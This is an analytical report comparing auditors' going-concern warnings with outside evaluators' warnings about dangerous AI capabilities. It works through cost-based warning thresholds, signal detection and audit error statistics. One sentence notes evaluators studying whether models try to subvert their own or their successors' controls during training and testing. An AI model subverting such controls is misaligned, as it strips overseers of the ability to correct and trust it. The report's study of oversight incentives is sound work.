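# Flagging dangerous AI capabilities under lopsided liability: what auditors' going-concern warnings show

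## Going-concern opinions and outside evaluation of AI models

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's published statement of substantial doubt that a company will stay in business over roughly the next year. An auditor who issues one may lose the client, but one who stays silent may end up in court if the company collapses. Outside evaluators of AI models now face a similar choice. They can raise an alarm that is unwelcome to the company that gives them access, or keep quiet and perhaps turn out to be wrong. Accounting researchers have decades of data on how auditors choose, because companies fail in public and audit reports stay on file. Almost no such data exists for AI evaluators, so this report looks to auditors for evidence. How much that evidence applies to AI evaluators depends on how similar the two jobs are.

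### The auditor's warning

An auditor is an accounting firm that checks a company's yearly financial statements and signs a public report on whether they give a fair picture. The company's managers write the statements, and the auditor tests them against evidence such as contracts, bank confirmations and minutes of board meetings. The company being audited pays the auditor. In the US, a committee of a listed company's board chooses the auditor and can replace it. The auditor may also have income from other work at stake. In *Reward for failure*, a study of British audit firms, Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues say the four biggest firms earn between 75% and 85% of their revenue from work other than auditing, and argue that partners have reason to keep clients happy for the sake of that work.

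Financial statements normally rest on the assumption that the company is a "going concern", meaning that it will stay in business, since a machine is worth more in a working factory than at a liquidation sale. For companies listed in the US, the rule on checking this assumption is *AS 2415*, whose provisions took effect in 1989. It belongs to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates those companies' auditors. The auditor starts with what the ordinary audit has found, such as repeated losses, a loan default or the departure of a main customer, and does not have to run extra procedures solely to look for such trouble. If these findings raise substantial doubt that the company can stay in business, the auditor obtains management's plans for dealing with them, such as selling assets or borrowing, and judges whether the plans are likely to work. If substantial doubt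 remains, the auditor adds a paragraph to the report that must contain the terms "substantial doubt" and "going concern".

Under the standard, auditors may not use conditional wording in the going-concern paragraph, such as saying there may be substantial doubt if losses continue. The paragraph is therefore either present or absent, which makes auditors' decisions easy to count. However, the standard puts no number on "substantial doubt", so two auditors with the same estimate of a company's chances could reach different decisions.

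The auditor looks ahead no more than one year from the date of the financial statements. Managers must also make their own evaluation, which covers one year from the day the company issues the statements, according to the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), a body that represents US audit firms. If a company closes its books on 31 December and publishes in March, the auditor's period therefore ends about three months before the managers' period.

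The PCAOB states that the auditor "is not responsible for predicting future conditions or events". If a company fails within the year without a warning, that does not in itself indicate poor work by the auditor, and readers should not take the absence of a warning as assurance that the company will survive. British auditors call this kind of warning a "material uncertainty related to going concern". Brackley and colleagues describe it as "a warning not a prediction" and point out that it does not mean the company is more likely than not to fail.

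They draw a stronger conclusion from this than the American regulator does. They argue that auditors should warn readily because a needless warning is better than a missing one, and that it is reasonable to expect a warning before every collapse unless directors hid information or events turned suddenly. An auditor could reject that expectation and still comply with the American rules. Anyone who scores auditors by counting collapses without warnings is assuming that the expectation is reasonable.

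### What AI evaluators do

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's model or reviews the developer's evidence about the model's risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three that work with the company: METR (a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models), SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators working with OpenAI.

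The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts outside evaluators' work by purpose. An evaluator may check the developer's own assessment by rerunning tests or reviewing the reasoning that leads from results to conclusion. It may use its own methods to test whether the conclusion holds. Or it may provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, which makes it closer to a contractor than an auditor. The Forum adds that outside assessments complement the developer's internal process rather than replace it.

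Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls during training, testing and internal use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for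 meaningful external testing* (2026).

Much of this newest work is about what models tend to do when nobody stops them, and less is about what they can do. The comparison with auditors is probably closest for capabilities, because the developer has set a written threshold and someone has to say whether the model has crossed it.

Evaluators of AI models have no equivalent of the auditor's prescribed going-concern paragraph. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession modelled partly on financial audit, whose members would verify developers' safety claims using confidential information. It describes present standards as nascent and notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on such information. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there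 were as yet no standards for what evaluators working inside a developer should see or how they should report it.

### Capability thresholds

A dangerous-capability threshold is a description, written by a model's developer, of what the model must be able to do before the developer treats it as needing stronger safeguards.

The biological example comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

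OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical level of cyberattack capability. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

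The third example is automated AI research, for which Anthropic gives two ways to cross the threshold. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of employing them. Or AI progress could double in speed, with automation plausibly causing much of the increase.

Phrases such as "significantly help" leave as much room for judgement as "substantial doubt" does. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI-research threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic can also change the wording of its thresholds, whereas an audit client does not set the meaning of "substantial doubt". Between February and July 2026, Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to version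 3.4, and the company clarified the AI-research threshold and revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Going-concern opinions and capability thresholds also differ in whether they account for mitigation. An auditor's substantial doubt is the doubt that remains after considering management's plans. A capability threshold describes a model before accounting for its safeguards, which developers assess in a second stage, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A model over the threshold is therefore more like a company that has defaulted on a loan than one with a going-concern opinion, because it has a serious problem that may still be under control.

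### Who makes the declaration

The developer usually announces whether its own AI model has dangerous capabilities. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. Government agencies and selected safety organisations were to test the model after that. On 3 September, OpenAI declared in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and released it the same day with stronger protections. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which contains its thresholds, a group of the company's own leaders oversees the process and recommends safeguards.

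At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers comment on the company's periodic risk reports. The policy requires such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one, or if a report covers a model over the AI-research threshold and its public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether a model is over that threshold, and a decision that it is not, which is the one an outsider would most want to check, does not trigger a review.

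Anthropic has gone beyond that minimum. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report which argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence on the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

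The closest equivalent to this in auditing is probably a qualified opinion, in which the auditor objects to part of the company's disclosures, rather than a going-concern warning. This is also not a capability warning, in the sense of an AI evaluator's declaration that a model has, or cannot be shown to lack, a dangerous capability. OpenAI's August announcement had the content of a capability warning, but it came from the developer, not an evaluator. An evaluator faces the auditor's full dilemma only when the developer has denied that the model has the capability, or has said nothing, and the evaluator doubts that the model lacks it.

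The division of labour is partly the same in both fields. Managers assess whether their company will survive and the auditor reviews that assessment, much as METR reviewed Anthropic's. The fields differ in who signs the conclusion. An auditor's opinion goes out under the auditor's name, a listed company needs it to complete its annual filing, and managers cannot remove a going-concern paragraph they dislike. An AI evaluator can publish its disagreement, within whatever terms it has accepted, but the developer's determination still stands. Anthropic wrote when it announced its work with Accenture that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility". That is a fair statement of accountability, and it also means the evaluator does not make the final determination.

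### Misses and false alarms

In auditing, a miss is a company that fails without a prior warning, and a false alarm is a company that receives a warning and survives. Audit researchers call these Type II and Type I errors. An auditor can judge a company's risk correctly and still produce a false alarm. Suppose an auditor correctly judges that ten companies each have a three-in-ten chance of failing within the year, and warns about all of them. About three will fail, and the other seven will count as false alarms.

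For AI models, a miss occurs when the evaluator gives no warning about a capability that the model turns out to have, and a false alarm occurs when the evaluator warns of a capability that does not appear. Both are harder to establish than a bankruptcy, which has a date and a court file. A model can have a dangerous ability that nobody discovers, or that does no damage because the safeguards hold or no one tries to misuse it. Counting only actual harm would turn many correct warnings into false alarms, so it is fairer to count the capability itself, even though it is harder to observe. A statement that the evaluator "cannot rule out" a capability is even harder to score, since it can be true when made even if the model later turns out to be harmless. With Astra, the question of whether the model had the capability was settled in under four weeks, but the developer made that judgment.

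Evaluations of AI models also have no fixed one-year period after which to check whether a warning was right. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it.

| | Auditing | AI evaluation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who may warn | Auditor | AI evaluator | Close in position, loose in power |
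| Party under examination | Client company | Developer | Close |
| First assessment | Client's managers | Developer's staff | Close |
| Formal declaration | Auditor, in a signed opinion | Usually the developer's executives | Loose |
| Test | "Substantial doubt" that remains after management's plans; a regulator sets the wording | Capability threshold, before safeguards; the developer sets the wording | Loose |
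| Period | Up to one year from the date of the accounts | None fixed | Loose |
| Bad outcome | Bankruptcy, public and dated | Capability, which can stay hidden, or harm, which may never follow | Loose |

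## The probability at which a warning becomes worth giving

A purely self-interested auditor would warn whenever it expected to lose more by staying silent than by warning. The probability of client failure that would justify a warning depends on how much the auditor would lose by warning about a client that survives and by not warning about one that fails. The same calculation applies to an AI evaluator deciding whether to declare a dangerous capability.

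### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that the client fails within the year. C_miss is what the auditor loses if it stays silent and the client fails. C_false is what it loses if it warns and the client survives. Suppose for now that being right costs nothing. Silence then costs the auditor p × C_miss on average, and a warning costs (1 − p) × C_false. Warning is the cheaper choice when

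p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the warning threshold, p*, the probability above which the auditor does better to warn:

p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*There's No Place Like Home* (Blay, Moon and Paterson, 2016) follows earlier audit research in writing the same threshold as 1 / (1 + C_miss / C_false). The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm. It is 10% if a miss costs the auditor nine times as much as a false alarm, and 50% if the two cost the same.

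Auditors usually risk losing the client if they raise a false alarm and being sued if they fail to warn of a failure. Blay and colleagues, citing a 2013 review of the field by Carson and colleagues, note that both errors can be costly even when the audit was done properly.

Suppose an audit firm that misses a failure has a 5% chance of facing a $20 million judgment, and a false alarm carries a 20% chance of losing a client worth $5 million in fees. Each mistake costs $1 million on average, so the threshold is 50%. If a change in the law halves the chance of a judgment, C_miss falls to $500,000 and the threshold rises to 67%. If the change doubles that chance instead, C_miss rises to $2 million and the threshold falls to 33%. A client with a 40% chance of failing would get a warning only in the last case, even though the auditor knows the same things about it in all three.

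The example assumes that the firm cares only about average losses. If a $20 million judgment would bankrupt a small firm, that firm has reason to count the risk as more than a $1 million loss, and so to warn earlier.

### The thresholds auditors state and the ones they use

In 2014 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, told managers that substantial doubt exists when it is "probable" that the company will be unable to meet its obligations within a year. *Heads Up — FASB issues ASU on going concern* (Mosco and Crowley, 2014) cites the board's explanation that one academic study put the threshold for substantial doubt at between 50% and 70%, while some people who commented on the draft standard put "probable" above 70%. *New challenges in a delicate process* (Journal of Accountancy, 2015) likewise describes the board's definition as slightly stricter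 than existing practice.

The formula can also be used to work out the cost ratio that each of these percentages implies. A threshold of 50% implies that a miss and a false alarm cost the auditor the same, and a threshold of 70% implies that a miss costs less than half as much as a false alarm. That would be odd in a profession that worries about lawsuits. It also fits badly with a finding cited by Blay and colleagues that only about one warned company in ten files for bankruptcy within a year. If auditors warned only above 50% and estimated the probability accurately, at least half of the warned companies should fail. Some do fail without filing for bankruptcy, but probably not enough to explain the difference. It seems more likely that auditors warn at lower probabilities than they say they do, or that they overestimate the risk of failure.

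An experiment supports the first of these explanations. In *Threshold adjustment in response to asymmetric loss functions*, Davis and Ashton (2002) gave experienced auditors two cases based on real companies, one in worse condition than the other. The auditors estimated each company's probability of failing and decided whether to disclose the problem. The threshold that best connected their estimates to their decisions was lower for the company in worse condition. In a second study, Davis and Ashton also asked some of the auditors what probability amounted to substantial doubt, and those stated thresholds did not fall.

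Davis and Ashton attribute the shift to the unequal costs of the two mistakes. Under the formula, this explanation works only if those costs differ between the two companies, because p* does not depend on p. They might well differ, since an auditor has fewer future fees to lose from a client close to collapse. The same pattern would appear if auditors understated the worse company's chance of failing when they wrote it down. In either case, an auditor's stated percentage is a poor guide to whether that auditor will give a warning.

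Studies of real audit reports disagree about how much the auditor's own costs matter. *Auditor economic incentives and going-concern opinions* (2002), a study of Belgian auditors, compares its results with those of two American studies. Krishnan and Krishnan's 1996 results suggested that litigation risk was an important factor in the auditor's decision. Louwers, in 1998, tested several variables meant to capture the auditor's losses and found none significant. Belgian auditors, who face little risk of litigation, were less likely to warn clients who paid higher fees.

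*The impact of expected outcomes on going-concern opinions* covers auditors, bankers and insolvency practitioners. As expected, they considered it a more important mistake to give a clean opinion to a company that will fail than to doubt a sound one, but these views did not correlate significantly with the opinions they gave. This is only weak evidence against the formula, because a mistake's general importance can differ from the harm it would do to the person who makes it. Still, the formula is safer as a description of the incentive than as a prediction of what a particular auditor will do.

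### When a correct warning is costly too

The audit formula assumes that a correct decision costs nothing, whether the auditor warns or not. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a paper on how computer programs should classify cases, sets out a more general rule that includes the audit formula as a special case. The rule assigns a cost to every combination of decision and outcome, including the correct ones, and picks the decision with the lowest expected cost.

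Let C_true be what the warner loses by giving a warning that proves right. A warning now costs p × C_true + (1 − p) × C_false on average, while silence still costs p × C_miss. The threshold becomes

p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss − C_true)

If each mistake costs $1 million, as before, a C_true of $500,000 raises the threshold from 50% to 67%. Halving the chance of a judgment has an equally large effect.

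Leaving out C_true probably does little harm for auditors. A client that fails would have paid little in future fees anyway, as Blay and colleagues point out, so the auditor loses little by offending it. Shareholders can still sue an auditor who warned, but *Breaking bad news may deter suits* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2013) reports that auditors who had warned were less likely to pay large settlements. C_true is therefore usually well below C_miss for an auditor.

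AI evaluators are in a different position, because a developer does not go out of business when a capability warning turns out to be right. It may even have its most valuable model yet, and it still decides who gets to test the next one. If it resents the warning, it can resent a correct one as much as a mistaken one, or more. Suppose then that a warning costs the evaluator the same amount, C, whether it is right or wrong. Putting C in place of both C_true and C_false simplifies the threshold to

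p* = C / C_miss

If C is $1 million and C_miss is $2 million, the threshold is 50%, up from 33% under the original formula. If C_miss is also $1 million, the threshold is 100%, and even an evaluator that is certain of the capability gains nothing by warning. Once C reaches C_miss, a purely self-interested evaluator never warns. Better tests would not change this, because the evaluator stays silent even when it has no doubts. Reducing the cost of false alarms would not help either, as long as a correct warning costs at least as much as a miss.

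Few people go into this work out of pure self-interest, and METR, for one, is a nonprofit. An evaluator may care about the harm that its silence would allow, and it may gain in reputation when a warning proves right. Call the first of these M and the second R, both measured in the same dollars as the costs. They push the threshold down:

p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss + M + R − C_true)

With all three costs at $1 million, M and R need to total only $2 million to lower the threshold from 100% to 33%. So a sense of mission can in principle lower the threshold, as lawsuits do for auditors.

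Reputation and mission don't always favor giving a warning. False alarms damage reputation too. If a mistaken warning costs the evaluator another $1 million in credibility, C_false doubles and the threshold in this example goes back up to 50%. R also depends on somebody finding out that the warning was right, and a dangerous capability can stay hidden. An evaluator that believes its future tests will prevent a great deal of harm will count lost access as a loss to its mission as well as its budget. That raises C_true and can make the evaluator feel justified in staying quiet.

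### Moving the threshold and improving the test

A change in costs alters how readily an auditor warns, but not how well the auditor can tell failing companies from sound ones. Signal detection theory, which deals with decisions made on uncertain evidence, treats these as separate quantities.

Suppose an auditor reduces everything it knows about each company to a single distress score. The scores of companies that will survive cluster towards the low end, and the scores of companies that will fail cluster higher up. The two clusters overlap because some sound companies look distressed and some companies that will fail look healthy. The auditor chooses a cut-off and warns every company that scores above it. The share of failing companies above the cut-off is the detection rate, and the share of sound companies above it is the false-alarm rate.

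Lowering the cut-off raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible cut-off gives a curve, and changing the cut-off only moves the auditor along it. To get more detections for the same number of false alarms, the auditor needs a better test, which pushes the two humps further apart and raises the whole curve.

The table below gives invented numbers for 1,000 troubled companies, of which 50 will fail. The test scores of failing and surviving companies form two bell curves of equal width, with centres 1.5 standard deviations apart on the weaker test and 2.5 apart on the sharper one. In each row, the auditor combines the test score with the 5% base rate to get a probability of failure, and warns if it is above the threshold.

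| Warning threshold | Weaker test: failing companies warned (of 50) | Weaker test: sound companies warned (of 950) | Sharper test: failing companies warned (of 50) | Sharper test: sound companies warned (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2 | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | 26 | 7 |
| 33% | 11 | 12 | 32 | 15 |
| 8% | 33 | 132 | 43 | 70 |

The first three thresholds come from the lawsuit example. With the weaker test, doubling the chance of a judgment lowers the auditor's threshold from 50% to 33% and raises the number of failures it catches from 6 to 11. Switching to the sharper test while keeping the threshold at 50% raises the number from 6 to 26.

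With the weaker test and a 50% threshold, the auditor warns only nine companies in total, because failure is rare and a weak test can seldom raise the estimate from 5% to above 50%. This may explain a result in *Strategic Auditor Behavior and Going‐Concern Decisions* (Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker, 1997). In its mathematical model of an auditor and a client who can switch auditors, the auditor warns less often when its forecast of the client's survival is noisier. A shortage of warnings can therefore come from weak evidence as well as from timidity.

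The same could happen to an AI evaluator. If everyone starts out thinking that a capability is unlikely, and the available tests are weak, an honest evaluator will mostly stay silent. The staff survey that METR criticised in Anthropic's risk report is an example of evidence too weak to move anyone's estimate far in either direction. But if the starting probability is above the threshold, weak tests lead to more warnings, because the evaluator warns unless something brings the estimate down. Now that GPT-6 Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, a starting probability above the threshold may be right for the models that follow it.

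The cost ratio matters less when a test separates the two groups well. *Prediction of going-concern status* (1987), a doctoral dissertation, describes a statistical model built from 165 companies that went bankrupt between 1980 and 1985 and 165 matched companies that did not. On companies left out of the fitting, the model correctly classified about 85% of the bankrupt ones and all of the others. Its best cut-off hardly moved when the assumed costs of the two mistakes changed. When the two groups' scores barely overlap, few companies fall between them, so any cut-off in the gap gives nearly the same result. Accuracy this high in a small matched sample probably overstates how well the model would perform in practice, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact figure.

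Real data can sometimes show whether auditors have moved along the curve or dropped below it. A revised Belgian standard that took effect in 2000 required auditors to check whether their clients met two financial and legal criteria. *Rules Rather than Discretion in Audit Standards* reports that misses then fell and false alarms rose, with both changes concentrated among companies that failed both criteria. Lowering the threshold for a warning would have both effects.

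Blay and colleagues found that US auditors outside the four biggest firms warned slightly more often when other auditors in their state had issued many first-time warnings the year before. They examined 6,566 of these auditors' yearly reports on financially distressed companies from 2001 to 2011. A typical increase in the state's earlier rate (one standard deviation) went with a rise of about 0.7 percentage points in the chance of a warning, against an average of 12.2%.

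The error rates help explain the extra warnings. If a weak local economy had caused them, more companies would also have failed, and error rates should have stayed about the same. If auditors had become more afraid of lawsuits, they would have lowered their thresholds, producing more false alarms but fewer misses. False alarms rose, but misses did not fall. Blay and colleagues take this as a sign that auditors gave too much weight to what their neighbours had just done, though they accept that their data cannot fully rule out economic causes. Judging these auditors by how often they warned would have ranked the least accurate ones highest.

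This matters for AI evaluation, where the organisations are few and follow each other's work closely. If one evaluator's alarm makes the others more nervous without giving them new evidence, a run of capability warnings could look like independent confirmation when most of them are reactions to earlier warnings.

### The warner's threshold and the public's

The same formula gives the best threshold for the public if we replace the warner's losses with everyone's. When an auditor misses a failure, the losses fall on lenders, suppliers, staff and shareholders who would have acted differently if warned. A false alarm can hurt a sound company by scaring off its lenders. The auditor bears only part of either loss, through lawsuits and lost fees, and may not bear the same share of each, so its threshold may differ from the public's.

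Auditors will warn too readily if courts hold them liable for far more than a warning would have saved, and too late if they worry more about losing clients.

People outside the profession also read "substantial doubt" differently. Ponemon and colleagues found that bankers and financial analysts attach a higher probability to the phrase than auditors do, while judges and legislative staff attach a lower one. Both differences could affect how likely failure must be before an auditor gives a warning. A banker who takes a warning to mean that failure is nearly certain may cut off credit, which gives the client more reason to be angry about a false alarm and so raises the auditor's threshold. A judge who thinks a modest risk should have been enough to justify a warning will have less patience with an auditor who kept quiet, which lowers the threshold.

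*Substantial doubt and the entropy of auditors’ going concern opinions* (Ittonen, Tronnes and Wong, 2017) tries to set a threshold from the reader's side using Shannon entropy, a measure of how much information one can expect to gain from learning an uncertain outcome. In the paper's sample, entropy peaked at a bankruptcy probability of 8%, far below the 50% to 70% that auditors are supposed to use. An auditor would choose 8% out of self-interest only if a miss cost it 11.5 times as much as a false alarm. But entropy takes no account of harm, so 8% is not the public's threshold either. With the weaker test in the table, an 8% threshold would mean warning 132 sound companies to catch 33 failing ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a needless warning does to a company.

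Regulators tend to look at only one side of this trade-off, the missed warnings. *Exploratory study on addressing going concern in statutory audits* (2025), by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, reports that Dutch auditors had included more warnings in their opinions on companies that later went bankrupt. The AFM wants the trend to continue. That is reasonable, but an auditor who put a warning in every opinion would score perfectly on the same measure. Blay and colleagues note that most earlier research, as well as legislation, has also concentrated on missed warnings.

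The public's threshold for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities could be very low. If a missed capability would do the public 100 times as much damage as a false alarm, the public would want a warning at a probability of about 1%. A low threshold calls for warnings like OpenAI's August statement that it "could not rule out" Critical capability in Astra. An evaluator whose own potential losses put its threshold at 50% would stay silent at probabilities between about 1% and 50%, which would be sensible given those losses.

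But a warning is worth that much to the public only if it prevents the damage. The public's counterpart to C_true is the harm that still happens after a correct warning. If the warning averted only a tenth of the damage, 90 of the 100 units would remain, and the public's threshold would rise from 1% to 1 / (1 + 100 − 90), or about 9%. If nobody acted on the warning, no probability would make it worth the cost of a false alarm.

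## How often auditors' warnings are right and wrong

The 2013 review by Carson and colleagues covers 88,359 American company-years (one company in one year) between 2000 and 2010, including 396 bankruptcies. Auditors had warned before 60.1% of the bankruptcies and missed the other 39.9%. They had also warned about 15.7% of the companies that survived. Of all the companies they warned about, 98.3% did not go bankrupt within a year.

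The last two figures seem at first to conflict, since auditors give no warning about most sound companies (the 15.7% figure), yet nearly all the warnings they do give are wrong (the 98.3% figure).

### Two error rates from one record

Working back from the published percentages gives these approximate counts:

| | Went bankrupt | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 238 | 13,810 | 14,048 |
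| Not warned | 158 | 74,153 | 74,311 |
| Total | 396 | 87,963 | 88,359 |

The 13,810 false alarms are 15.7% of the 87,963 survivors and 98.3% of the 14,048 warnings. Audit researchers call either percentage the "Type I error rate". Hardies, Vandenhaute and Breesch (2018), in *An Analysis of Auditors' Going-Concern Reporting Accuracy in Private Firms*, put the usual rate at about 15%, while Blay and colleagues put it at 90%. They don't really disagree, because they use different denominators. The 15.7% is the false-alarm rate proper because it describes how auditors treat sound companies, whereas the 98.3% depends just as much on how rare bankruptcy is.

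The base rate of bankruptcy in this population was very low, at 0.45% of all company-years. With 222 survivors for every bankruptcy, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct warnings. Among companies that received a warning, the chance of bankruptcy was 1.7%, which is still low but about eight times the 0.21% chance among companies that received none.

The likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, is a better measure of how informative a warning is. Here it is 60.1 / 15.7, or about 3.8, so a company heading for bankruptcy was about 3.8 times as likely to have a warning as one that would survive. Multiplying the odds of bankruptcy before the warning (1 to 222) by 3.8 gives the odds after it (1 to 58), which is the same 1.7% probability as before.

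The likelihood ratio does not depend on the base rate. If 10% of companies had gone bankrupt and the auditors' detection and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, about 30% of their warnings would have come true. Similarly, most of an AI evaluator's warnings about a rare capability could be false alarms, even with a decent test.

If 1.7% were the auditors' threshold for issuing a warning, a miss would have to be about 58 times as bad for them as a false alarm, which seems far too high for people who worry about losing clients. More likely, auditors who write "substantial doubt" mean something broader than a bankruptcy filing in the next twelve months.

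### What counts as a failure

A company can go out of business without filing for bankruptcy. It can sell itself, wind up quietly or stop filing reports, and a study that counts only bankruptcies will treat it as a survivor. In 2014 Donald Whalen, of the data firm Audit Analytics, examined a fall in the number of American going-concern warnings. Accounting Today quotes his conclusion that most of the fall came from companies that had received a warning the year before and then dropped out of the population. Some of them had probably gone out of business, in which case their auditors' warnings were right.

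Another example is the special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that raises money from investors to buy a business and must return the money and dissolve if it finds none by a deadline. An auditor has good reason to doubt that such a company will exist in a year. But returning the money on schedule is not a bankruptcy, so a bankruptcy count would treat the warning as a false alarm. SPACs received 87% of the warnings to American finance companies in fiscal year 2022, according to the *2023 Going Concerns Report* (2023).

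How often auditors warn of a bankruptcy also depends on its type. American companies can file under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code, which leads to liquidation, or Chapter 11, which lets them reorganise and often carry on. *An analysis of Chapter 11 and Chapter 7 bankruptcy filings* covers public companies that filed between 2008 and 2012. Auditors were more likely to have warned about those that filed under Chapter 7, which were also in significantly worse condition. Auditors will therefore look less alert in a sample with many Chapter 11 cases.

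The share of warnings that come true depends on how long one waits for a bankruptcy. Bosman, in *Accountability under pressure*, estimates that less than 1% of Dutch companies with a warning were bankrupt 12 months after the date of their accounts, and 8% were bankrupt after 36 months.

In Blay and colleagues' American sample, auditors signed their reports an average of 83 days after the end of the financial year, and about 100 days after it when they gave a warning. Counting one year from the date of the accounts therefore leaves less than nine months for a typical warning to come true. Blay and colleagues count from the date of the auditor's opinion, which is fairer to the auditor.

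In a 1995 study, George Nogler dropped the time limit and tracked 157 warned companies until their cases were resolved. In a 2004 follow-up of resolved cases, he found that over 70% of the companies had provided value to shareholders over 12 to 18 years. A matched group that had never been warned did about as well. A company can be in real danger and get through it, so good results years later don't show that a warning was a mistake.

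Dutch auditors gave 504 warnings in 2019 and 1,759 in 2020, when the pandemic made many companies' prospects uncertain. Meanwhile, the bankruptcies that Bosman identified among companies required to have an audit fell from 70 to 35, so hardly any of the extra warnings can have been followed by bankruptcy within the year. The auditors can hardly be blamed, because in the spring of 2020 nobody knew how long the pandemic would last or how much help governments would give.

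### Which companies are in the sample

In older American samples, between 80% and 90% of warned companies avoided bankruptcy for a year, compared with 98.3% in Carson and colleagues' data. This difference could arise without auditors becoming less accurate. Bankruptcy is more common among companies already in trouble, so more warnings come true in a sample of such companies.

Blay and colleagues' main sample contains only companies that had a loss or negative operating cash flow, were audited by firms outside the four biggest, and had not received a warning the year before. Auditors gave 803 first-time warnings, and 93.0% of the warned companies did not go bankrupt within a year. Auditors gave no warning before 43 of the sample's 99 bankruptcies.

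These counts give a false-alarm rate of 11.6% and a likelihood ratio of 4.9, not far from the 15.7% and 3.8 for the wider population. Yet 7.0% of the warnings came true, compared with 1.7% in the wider population. The main reason is that 1.5% of these company-years ended in bankruptcy, over three times the share in the wider population. With that 1.5% bankruptcy rate, 5.5% of warnings would have come true even if the likelihood ratio had been 3.8.

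The newest American figures come from *Going concern opinions*, by the software company Ideagen, which counts warnings in over 6,700 annual reports for the 2025 fiscal year. Auditors warned 19.6% of the companies, down from a recent peak of 24.3% in 2022. The rate was 36% among smaller companies and 0.3% among the largest group, so the overall average is a poor guide to either. Size here means the market value of a company's shares, so a large company in serious trouble may have dropped out of the top group before its auditor gives a warning. The 0.3% therefore probably makes auditors of big companies look more reluctant to warn than they are.

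Over 70% of the 2025 warnings were repeats from the year before. Suppose an auditor warns a company five years in a row and the company goes bankrupt after the fifth warning. A yearly count would show one correct warning and four false alarms, even though the auditor recognised the trouble from the start.

Repeated warnings can also make auditors look better than they are at spotting new trouble. Hardies and colleagues studied 1,375 distressed Belgian private companies that ceased to exist within a year of their accounts between 2008 and 2013. Auditors had given no warning for 69.3% of them. They missed only 5.3% of the companies that already had a warning from the year before, but 87.4% of those that did not. About two-thirds of the correct warnings were therefore repeats from the previous year.

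The 69.3% includes companies that disappeared in mergers and takeovers. An auditor has no reason to warn about a healthy company that a competitor buys, so this wide definition of failure probably inflates the number of misses.

Auditors' errors at banks follow the opposite pattern from their errors in the general population. *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure* (2025) covers 414 publicly traded American banks from 2002 to 2023. Auditors missed 89.7% of the failures, but only 65.2% of the banks they warned survived the next year. The sample has 4,992 yearly observations and a 3.1% failure rate, so these percentages imply 155 failures and 46 warnings, 16 of which were correct.

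A warned bank had about a one-in-three chance of failing, and the likelihood ratio was about 17. Auditors seem to have set a very high threshold, warning only about banks in extreme danger. They had reason to hesitate, because a warning could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money.

### Collapses without a warning in Britain and America

The recent figures least favorable to auditors come from Britain. Brackley and colleagues, who work with the Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield, studied the 250 largest publicly traded companies, by revenue, that entered liquidation between 2010 and 2022. They read the last audit report before each liquidation and counted a statement of material uncertainty about the company's future, or any modified opinion, as a warning. Three in four of these reports contained no warning.

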